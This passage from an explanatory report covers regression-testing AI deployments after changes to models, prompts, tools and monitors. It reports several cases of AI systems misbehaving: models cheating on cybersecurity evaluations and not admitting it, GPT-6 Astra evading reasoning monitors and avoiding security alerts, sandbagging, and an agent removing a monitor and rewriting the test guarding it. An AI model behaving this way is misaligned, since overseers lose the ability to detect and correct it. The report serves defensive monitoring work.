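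Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder. On two sets of safety prompts, anchor-based probes had an AUROC of 94.9 and 87.5 points on the model they were trained on, and 86.4 and 83.6 on other models. Ordinary probes either don't fit those other models or do little better than chance on them. Some transfers of anchor-based probes failed. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 52 to 53 points on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A new probe trained on that model reached 78.5, so the model's activations did contain the information. If the coding assistant's model B came from a different developer, an anchor-based probe might give the team a monitor on the first day, but the team would need to test it on labelled prompts run through model B to find out whether it worked.

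## Whether monitors that read outputs and reasoning still work

A classifier that reads text usually loses less accuracy than a probe when the weights change, because a plan to steal a password looks much the same whether model A or model B writes it. The classifier can still lose some accuracy, because it was tuned on model A's text and model B may write differently.

A model's wording may change between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks designed to be impossible. When Sol cheated, it tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation. Where both models wrote little reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra, partly because of this milder wording. The language a model reasons in may also change. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues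 (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that DeepSeek-R1 occasionally reasoned in Chinese whatever language the user wrote in.

Longer sessions can raise the false-alarm rate per session above its limit even if the monitor judges each step as well as before. Suppose each harmless step has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others. A harmless session of 10 steps then has a 1.0% chance of a false alarm, which just meets the coding assistant's limit. If model B works for 100 steps at a time, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

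A new model may also act without writing much reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), some wrote almost no reasoning for the step that broke the rules. A monitor that searches for an incriminating sentence would find none, so it would have to detect the harm from the commands. That is harder if the new model is more capable than the one the monitor was tuned on, because the new model may use methods missing from the monitor's training examples.

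### Testing the monitor on new transcripts

Rerunning the monitor on the team's existing labelled transcripts from model A can only show that the monitor is still installed correctly. Neither the transcripts nor the monitor has changed, so the scores will be the same as last time.

The team has to elicit bad behaviour from model B, so it gives B tasks that are easier to pass by cheating, with the same tools, system prompt and reasoning settings that customers will use. It then labels each session as bad or harmless without consulting the monitor. A program can do some of the labelling, for example by comparing the test files before and after the session. The team then runs the monitor, with its existing threshold, on both the bad sessions and a set of harmless ones.

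Old transcripts are still useful as starting points. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had the new model write the final turn while another language model simulated the tools. Given a real session and a simulated one, a judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

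Suppose the coding assistant's reasoning monitor caught 380 of 400 sessions (95%) in which model A tampered with tests, and 176 of 200 (88%) with model B. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit proportions near 0 or 1, are about 92% to 97% for model A and 83% to 92% for model B. The difference is 7 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of misses more than doubled, from 5% to 12%.

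The assistant's monitor was required to flag at least 90% of such sessions. The estimate of 88% is too low, but the interval includes 90%, so someone could argue that the monitor hasn't failed. The team should decide before the test how to treat such a result. If the evidence has to show that the monitor meets the requirement, the whole interval should lie above 90%, which means flagging at least 189 of 200 sessions.

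Each model wrote its own sessions, so the sessions don't form pairs and McNemar's test doesn't apply. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of model A's sessions involved crude tampering, and the monitor caught all 200 of those and 180 of the 200 subtle ones. If model B's set has 40 crude sessions and 160 subtle ones, an equally good monitor would catch 40 + 144 = 184, or 92%. The mix would then explain 3 points of the 7-point drop in recall. Those 3 points are a real loss if B tampers more subtly than A on the same tasks, but not if the team wrote harder tasks for B. Lowering the threshold or retraining the monitor might restore the old recall, but the changed monitor would need checking too.

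### When the new model rarely misbehaves

If model B tampers with tests in 0.2% of ordinary sessions, the team needs about 100,000 sessions to collect 200 bad ones, and it can't use the monitor to find them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied a set of monitoring tests to two models, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on one dataset, which left no cases to score. OpenAI withholds results from tests of this kind if they are based on fewer than three positive cases, though even three are far too few to estimate a monitor's recall.

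A monitor may raise fewer flags because a model behaves better or because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour, so developers need to measure recall as well as count flags. In the simulation of past coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor gave 73 serious flags to Sol and 34 to Astra, which OpenAI takes as evidence that Astra behaves better. The number of correct flags is the number of bad sessions multiplied by the monitor's recall, so a fall in recall from 90% to 42% would have produced the same drop with no improvement in behaviour. This could have happened, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and its other tests found that Astra reveals less there. Some of the improvement is probably real. In a test that looked at actions, Sol attacked a planted off-limits target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and Astra never did. Only measuring recall on Astra's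 own bad sessions could show how much of the drop in flags comes from better behaviour.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks, but the exclusion misses any task in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

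A team can collect more examples of bad sessions by telling the model to misbehave. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives a real coding task and a secret instruction to sabotage something, and OpenAI deletes that instruction before the monitor reads the transcript. The team can generate as many examples this way as its budget allows. But a model that is told to misbehave may write quite differently from one that cuts corners on its own, so the team should report the monitor's recall separately for each kind of session.

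### What a monitor of reasoning assumes

A monitor that reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers) works only if that reasoning is readable and contains whatever drives the action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that these conditions may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect them.

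Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned the two assumptions into measures called legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. If the question is in English, a full derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it leaves out how the 25 was calculated.

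They score only difficult questions that the model answered correctly. On an easy question, the model may find the answer without writing anything, and its reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. Wrong answers often come with confused reasoning, so including them would make the score partly reflect the model's ability. To check the grader, they deliberately damaged good reasoning. Encoding the text or turning it into nonsense reduced legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps reduced coverage.

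They then scored five models on hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and puzzles:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These figures are most useful as a baseline for the next version, but the team has to use the same grader for both. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the grades in the table. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded instead, Qwen3's legibility was 93.6%. A more capable grader may also treat a missing step as obvious, so changing the grader could raise coverage even if the model's reasoning hadn't changed.

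Emmons and colleagues scored the models' internal reasoning, not the summaries many products show. A company that rents its model may get only a summary, and even outside evaluators sometimes can't see the reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

High coverage on benchmark questions also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures when a model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed, a situation in which earlier work had suggested that monitoring is reliable.

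### Measuring whether a monitor can use the reasoning

OpenAI's tests measure detection directly. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. The tests, from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, have three designs.

In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, as when a mathematical problem requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, researchers can check a property of the result, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it. Intervention and process tests work even if the model doesn't misbehave.

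Intervention tests have to allow for runs in which the hint made no difference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of runs without a hint and 80% with it. At least 50 of every 80 correct answers, or 62.5%, are then due to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of correct runs in which the monitor blames the hint by this minimum share, and caps the result at 1:

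score = min(P(monitor blames the hint | hint given, answer correct) / R, 1).

If the monitor identifies the hint as the cause in half of those runs, the score is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A monitor that always identified the hint as the cause would get a perfect score, so the score should be reported with a false-positive rate.

OpenAI scores monitors with "g-mean²", the squared geometric mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which equals their product. Both kinds of error lower the score, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. But the score can't replace separate requirements for each rate, because monitors with very different false-alarm rates can score the same. A monitor that catches 88% of bad sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones scores 0.88 × 0.99 = 0.87. One that catches 97% and flags 10% also scores 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.87, with ten times as many false alarms.

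OpenAI runs each test with three versions of the monitor. One reads only the reasoning, another reads only the actions and outputs, and the third reads everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does. Comparing their results shows how much the reasoning contributes to detection.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists a decrease in monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important safety facts about the launch. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's average score was lower than Sol's at most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor read only the reasoning and when it read everything. Astra's score was higher than Sol's when the monitor read only actions.

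Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, often almost nothing. When OpenAI compared sessions with long reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In one of those two, Astra's answers shifted in response to the added information, but its reasoning gave a different justification that seemed independent of that information.

Comparing sessions of equal length helps find the cause, but it is the wrong comparison for a release decision because customers choose a reasoning setting, not a length. At the medium setting, Astra wrote much shorter reasoning than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. The coding assistant's team should therefore test its monitor at the settings it will offer customers.

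Greater openness explains only part of Astra's higher score for actions. In some tests, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra hid the figures less skilfully. A few other gains came from the monitor misjudging Sol.

OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. A model that can do this may be able to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

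Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The study behind it found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In Astra, however, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not fully explained the rise when it released the model, though it was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalised the reasoning directly. A team relying on the earlier trend would have expected controllability to fall, which is a good reason to test every version.

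Controllability is only an indirect sign of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with six monitorability tests across 12 models and found that the correlation depended on both the instruction and the test.

OpenAI therefore also tested evasion directly, using the secret sabotage tasks. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only its reasoning. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor built for the test, which read the whole session and was allowed many false alarms. OpenAI's production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that calls the security team. When told to do badly on an evaluation without revealing it, Astra could also get past monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. This suggests that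 evasion is mostly limited to harmful tasks that need little written reasoning, although Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

Later reports suggest that the problem affects more than one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links better base models and some architecture changes to stronger performance without written reasoning, and links reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to greater controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

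### Monitorability as a condition of release

Emmons and colleagues recommend measuring legibility and coverage before each deployment. A stricter policy would block a release if monitorability fell too far. OpenAI has moved toward this by promising not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. To work as a release check, such a promise needs a numerical limit, a set of tests and a fixed monitor.

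Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, doing more computation before writing anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A shared standard would put a developer at less of a disadvantage if it gave up some capability to keep its models' reasoning readable.

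The main objection to relying on legibility and coverage scores is that they describe default behaviour. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for a model that hides its reasoning strategically. Such a model could score 99% on benchmark questions and still omit incriminating reasoning. If release depended on the scores, developers would also be tempted to train models to raise them. Emmons and colleagues advise against this, because the scores could then improve without the reasoning becoming more informative.

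This is a good reason not to rely on default measures alone, but a weak reason to drop them. Most of Astra's decline came from short or missing reasoning, which can occur without any intent to conceal and which default tests detect well. Tests of deliberate evasion, in which a model is told to evade a monitor, can cover part of the rest. A success proves that evasion is possible, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions.

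OpenAI describes Astra as better behaved but more difficult to monitor, and whether to block such a model is a harder question. The share of sessions with undetected misbehaviour is the share with any misbehaviour multiplied by the monitor's miss rate. If model A misbehaves in 0.2% of sessions and the monitor misses 10% of those, 0.02% go undetected. If model B misbehaves in 0.1% of sessions and the monitor misses 20% of those, the result is the same. But the team can be much less sure of B's rate of misbehaviour, because it has a worse monitor to measure it with. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats readable reasoning as one consideration among many and accepts that other safety benefits might outweigh it.

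For a deployed system, requiring a minimum recall from the monitor in use is better than banning any decline in how readable the reasoning is, because a monitor that also reads actions may catch sabotage that the reasoning no longer reveals. Deliberate underperformance needs a separate requirement, since the actions alone can look like an honest failure.

Extra training may repair a model that fails the condition. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses neither labels nor a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in each of three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. These were test models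 with known defects, and a commercial model may respond differently. The extra training also changes the weights, so the team would have to repeat its tests of the refusals and the activation probe.

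## Checking changes to prompts, tools and serving software

Changes outside the weights can affect a system as much as a new model does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the model Devstral-2 on 500 programming tasks with two scaffolds. With the same weights and sampling settings, it solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. The scaffolds came from different developers, so a company's ordinary edits will usually matter less. But a small edit can still weaken a refusal or let a request bypass a monitor, and retesting only the weights won't reveal the problem.

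### How these changes cause harm

A prompt edit can change a deployed system's behavior immediately. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February.

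Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts and watching the answers help people notice a bad prompt after it goes live. xAI already had a review process and somebody got around it, so preventing a bad prompt from going live takes software that blocks unreviewed prompts from loading.

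A new tool can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. If the model had only been able to write text, a person would have had to submit the form. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

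Software that trims or summarises a long conversation can remove something the model needs. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, and the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. A faulty summariser could similarly drop an instruction, such as a customer's request to leave the payment code alone.

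New routes to the model are risky because a monitor covers only the traffic that reaches it. Suppose the coding assistant's reasoning monitor runs in the service behind the chat window. If an engineer adds a nightly job that calls the model directly, the job will work normally, but the monitor won't receive its sessions.

The team can inspect the code and send a request to find out for certain whether the nightly job passes through the monitor. Whether the assistant will misuse a new tool depends on its behaviour, so the team has to run whole tasks many times to find out.

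### Exact checks for a tool that writes to a repository

Until now, the coding assistant has edited only a copy of the customer's code inside its sandbox. Suppose the company adds a tool that writes those edits to a branch of the customer's repository, the shared store of the program's code. The model and the monitors stay the same.

The tool conflicts with an existing requirement, because programs in the sandbox may have no network connection and the tool needs one. Opening the sandbox to the network would give the same connection to every program the assistant runs. It is safer to keep the sandbox closed and build a separate service, called a gateway, which takes the proposed edit, sends it to the monitor, and writes it to the repository only if the monitor raises no flag. The team can then check five properties exactly:

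| Property | Check | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Every route to the repository passes through the monitor | Send a session with a unique code word through each route | A code word is missing from the monitor's log |
| The tool has only the approved permissions | Compare its permissions with the list, then try to write to the main branch | There is an extra permission, or the write succeeds |
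| The monitor receives the whole tool call | Put a different code word in every field | The monitor's input lacks one of them |
| Nothing reaches the repository while the monitor is down | Switch the monitor off, delay it, and make it return nonsense | Any write succeeds |
| The live prompt is the reviewed one | Compare the hashes of the two texts | The hashes differ |

The first check covers only the routes that somebody has listed. To look for others, the team can draw a diagram with an arrow from each program to every program it can call, then delete the monitor from it. If a path still leads from a customer's request to the repository, that path bypasses the monitor. The diagram may be incomplete, so only the gateway should hold the password for the repository. Any forgotten route then fails with an error instead of letting unmonitored code into the repository. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI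 says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* mentions similar advice from three US government agencies, including the standards institute NIST. In October 2026, they recommended sending agents' necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and testing such controls before deployment.

Permissions can match the approved list exactly and still be too broad. Many companies automatically run programs whenever somebody adds code to a branch, and those programs may have access to passwords and the network. Permission to write to a branch can therefore allow the system to run code outside the sandbox. The team should find out what a write triggers before it approves the list.

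The code words in the fields catch an easy mistake. The assistant's old tools put everything that mattered in a field called "command", but the new tool has separate fields for the branch, the file and the edit. If the software that prepares the monitor's input copies only the command field, the monitor will receive an empty line for every write and flag nothing. The gateway should also confirm that the edit it writes is identical to the one the monitor read.

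In engineering, a system fails closed if it blocks requests when a safeguard stops working. (Shire and Kim instead use the phrase for a probe that raises too many alarms.) An asynchronous monitor, which reads sessions while the agent keeps working, can't guarantee this. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor of this kind that can stop a conversation, but by then the agent may already have written to the repository. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and still advises human approval for consequential actions. The coding assistant's gateway could let the assistant keep reading files during the check but hold every write until the monitor returns a result.

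Exact checks can also test how the software trims long conversations, if it does so by deleting text. The team puts a code word in an instruction, runs a long session that includes an idle hour, and searches for the word in the text sent to the model on each later turn. If a language model summarizes the conversation instead, the code word may survive in one run and disappear in the next, so the team has to repeat the test.

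Engineers can also turn past failures into exact tests. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records everything unpredictable in an agent's run, such as the model's replies and tool results, so that engineers can replay those parts while running new code for the rest. For example, if the assistant once tried to delete a customer's branch, the team could replay that tool call against every new version of the permission check. For all six recorded failures in a benchmark, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on harmless and corrected versions. Full replays gave identical results in 20 repetitions. The benchmark is very small and used simulated models, and a replay can't predict what the model would do with a different prompt.

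All these checks can show that the monitor receives an edit. They can't show that it will recognise a harmful one.

### Repeated trials of whole tasks

The team still needs to know whether the assistant writes only what the customer asked for, whether it follows instructions hidden in a file, and whether the monitor detects harmful edits as reliably as harmful commands. In each trial, the assistant gets a complete task and a disposable copy of a repository. A program then compares the copy before and after the trial.

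A mistake may become more serious without becoming more frequent. Suppose the team hides the text "also delete the access checks" in a file, and the assistant obeys it in 3 of 150 runs, both before and after it gains the new tool. A regression test would show no change. But the assistant used to damage only a copy in its sandbox, and now it can damage the customer's code. The team should therefore decide again whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable.

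One run per task is far too few. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation, but not enough to make small differences meaningful. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

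Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not make runs repeatable. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file, put its edit in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

The number of runs a team needs depends on the smallest change it wants to detect, δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

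n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs of the whole set. The median σ in these experiments was 1.5 points, so a 2-point change takes 9 runs and a 1-point change takes 36. With 500 tasks, the 9 runs for each version come to 9,000 attempts. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the paired statistics used for new weights can reduce this.

A statistically significant difference between two runs is weak evidence that the systems themselves differ. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons showed a "significant" difference at the 5% level. In those cases, the tests had correctly detected a difference between two particular runs.

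A team that closely watches one important task faces a similar cost. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop with 90% probability takes about 100 trials per scenario. That is about right if the team already knows the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If it has to measure both versions, each needs about 215 trials. Bhardwaj calculates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run, which is too much for a product whose prompt changes every week.

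Sequential testing reduces the cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the assistant used to succeed in 90% of runs, and the team wants to know whether that has fallen to 80%. Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 to a running total, and each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. The team reports a regression if the total reaches 2.89 and passes the change if it falls to −2.25. These limits give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall to 80%. Five failures in a row at the start would end the test, and so would 20 successes. On average, the test takes about 55 runs, roughly half as many as a test with a fixed number of runs. If the money runs out before the total reaches either limit, the result is inconclusive and shouldn't count as a pass.

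In Bhardwaj's experiments, which ran 7,605 trials of five models in three scenarios, sequential testing reduced the number of trials needed by 78%. Bhardwaj also compared "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise behaviour such as an agent's use of tools. The fingerprints detected regressions with 86% power where pass/fail tests had none. This evidence comes from one researcher testing his own method. The trials cost only $227, or about 3 cents each, so the tasks were probably much simpler than a real coding session. Fingerprints would also be little help in checking the new repository tool, because the assistant will certainly behave differently with another tool and the team needs to know whether it behaves worse.

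Mutation testing, another of Bhardwaj's methods, checks whether a test suite can detect faults. Engineers break part of the system on purpose and then run the suite. The coding assistant's team could delete the prompt's instruction never to edit tests, or remove the rule that protects the main branch. If the suite still passes, either it doesn't test that protection or another layer provides the same protection. This takes an hour or two, and the team learns more from it than from another thousand runs of a suite that can't detect the fault.

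Ordinary coding tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so the team needs other ways to judge a run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends checking properties that should hold across runs. For example, renaming a variable in the customer's code shouldn't affect whether the assistant asks permission to write. *CASPER* (2026) tries to group related tasks automatically so that a team can score each group separately. Zhou would rerun a fixed suite after changes to the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results, or a large part of the documents the system consults.

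### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's post-mortem of its August and September 2025 bugs shows how easily behavioural tests can miss a fault in the serving software. Three bugs overlapped, one of which put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers.

The first bug began on 5 August, when the routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic deployed a fix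 on 4 September.

The third bug involved the choice of the next token. The software keeps the most probable tokens and picks one of them at random. Some calculations used 16 bits and others 32, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes discarded that token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in late August 2025 when its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. The post-mortem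 doesn't give the share of requests affected by this bug or by the one that produced foreign characters.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had released changes to small groups first, but it gives several reasons why these checks failed. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the scores changed little. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

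By a rough calculation, a noisy benchmark could have done little to reveal the misrouting in early August. If a misrouted request succeeded only 40% of the time instead of 80%, then with 0.8% of requests affected, the average success rate would fall by 0.32 percentage points. By the formula above, with σ at 1.5 points, the team would need about 345 runs of the whole benchmark on each version to detect that drop. A canary release to 1,000 requests would include about eight affected ones.

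Exact checks would have been much more sensitive. If each request's log entry records the kind of server that handled it, a program can count the short requests sent to servers meant for long conversations, and any count above zero indicates a bug. For the token bug, engineers could compare the fast method's results with those of a slow, reliable one, using the same probabilities at many batch sizes. Anthropic later switched to the exact method, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

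The post-mortem covers answer quality and reports no failed safeguards. But the same routing error could send some of the coding assistant's requests to servers that don't run its activation probe. Comparing the request counts in the model's log and the probe's log would reveal that too, because they should be equal.

### Prompts written for an older model

Engineers usually adjust a prompt by trial and error until the current model does what they want, so the wording compensates for that model's habits. Suppose model A often ignored the instruction to ask before writing to a repository, so the team put it in capitals and repeated it three times. When model B replaces it, the new model might follow the instruction so strictly that it asks before every small edit, and customers might start approving without reading. The permission check would still work, but customers' approval would be a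 weaker safeguard.

*AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a "behavioural specification" that a new model may interpret differently. For example, it may follow some instructions more strictly or apply safety rules more aggressively. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), researchers kept their prompts fixed and changed the model that judged whether search results were relevant. The effect of changing the model depended on the prompt. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the items that the older model had judged correctly. A more detailed, rubric-based prompt led to much higher rates of these new errors in nearly all the model families tested.

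An instruction written for a newer model can also make an older one perform worse. Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code because Claude Opus 4.7 was verbose, but the limits lowered the older Opus 4.6's score too. The company now tells its engineers to apply an instruction written for a particular model to that model only.

When model B arrives, the coding assistant's team should test it first with the old prompt, then with a revised one, to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure used by the company Tursio. Engineers run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run a separate regression test on the current workload and add any new failures to the first set. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to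 a couple of weeks. But after enough rewriting, a prompt can pass a fixed set of tests without working well on anything else, so the team should set aside some tests that nobody looks at while editing.

Stored memory needs checking too, because the old model may have written the notes that the new one reads. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tests this with 48 invented histories, each with 160 questions. The answers are random codes, so a model can't guess them or know them from its training. The study also replaces the embedding model, which turns each note into a list of numbers so that software can search for it. The old and new embedding models both produce 1,024 numbers per note, so a mixture of the two would pass a format check and causes no error in the software. Only questions with known answers could show whether the search still finds the right notes.

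### Who may change the tests

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a code change by one of its AI agents had removed a monitor and replaced the test guarding it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. If the author of a change can edit an exact check, the author can make any change pass. The author, whether a person or an agent, should therefore be unable to edit the test that guards a safety layer.

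For the coding assistant, the team could keep these tests in a separate repository that only the owners of the safety layers can edit. The build system, which tests each change before release, would fetch them from there and ignore any copies in the proposed change. It would also compare the tests that ran with a fixed list to detect any that had been deleted. If the company uses the assistant to work on its own code, neither the assistant's new tool nor any other agent the assistant starts may have permission to write to that repository.

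The monitor should also run where a change's author can't alter it. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that the monitor for OpenAI's coding product Codex runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which the agent can't change. An agent that can edit only the application's code can't remove a monitor that runs in that service.

Reviewers add some protection, but they miss problems. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused Claude Code to lose its reasoning. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

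Sometimes a guarding test has to change, for instance because the monitor has a new name or message format. The monitor's owner can then update the test in a separate change and release that first. In a small company, the same engineer may own the monitor and write most of the code. The company can still require a second person to approve edits to the guarding tests, and these edits should be rare enough that the extra step adds little work.

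## Checking changes to the monitors themselves

Suppose the coding assistant's company keeps model B but replaces its reasoning monitor. The old and new monitors can read the same sessions, so they are easier to compare than two models that each write their own sessions. Finding out which sessions were harmful is harder, because most of what the team knows about past misuse came from the old monitor.

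The team usually tests the new monitor on labelled cases first, then on replays of past traffic and incidents, and finally on live traffic without letting it act. The data become more realistic at each step, but the team knows the right answer for fewer cases.

### Labelled cases

McNemar's test applies here because both monitors are run on the same cases, so the results are paired. In a hypothetical set of 400 sessions with test tampering, the old monitor catches 360 and the new one catches 372. The new monitor catches 22 that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught, so the test statistic is (22 − 10)²/32 = 4.5, and the improvement is probably real. Someone should still read the 10 sessions that only the old monitor caught, because they may all involve the same method of tampering.

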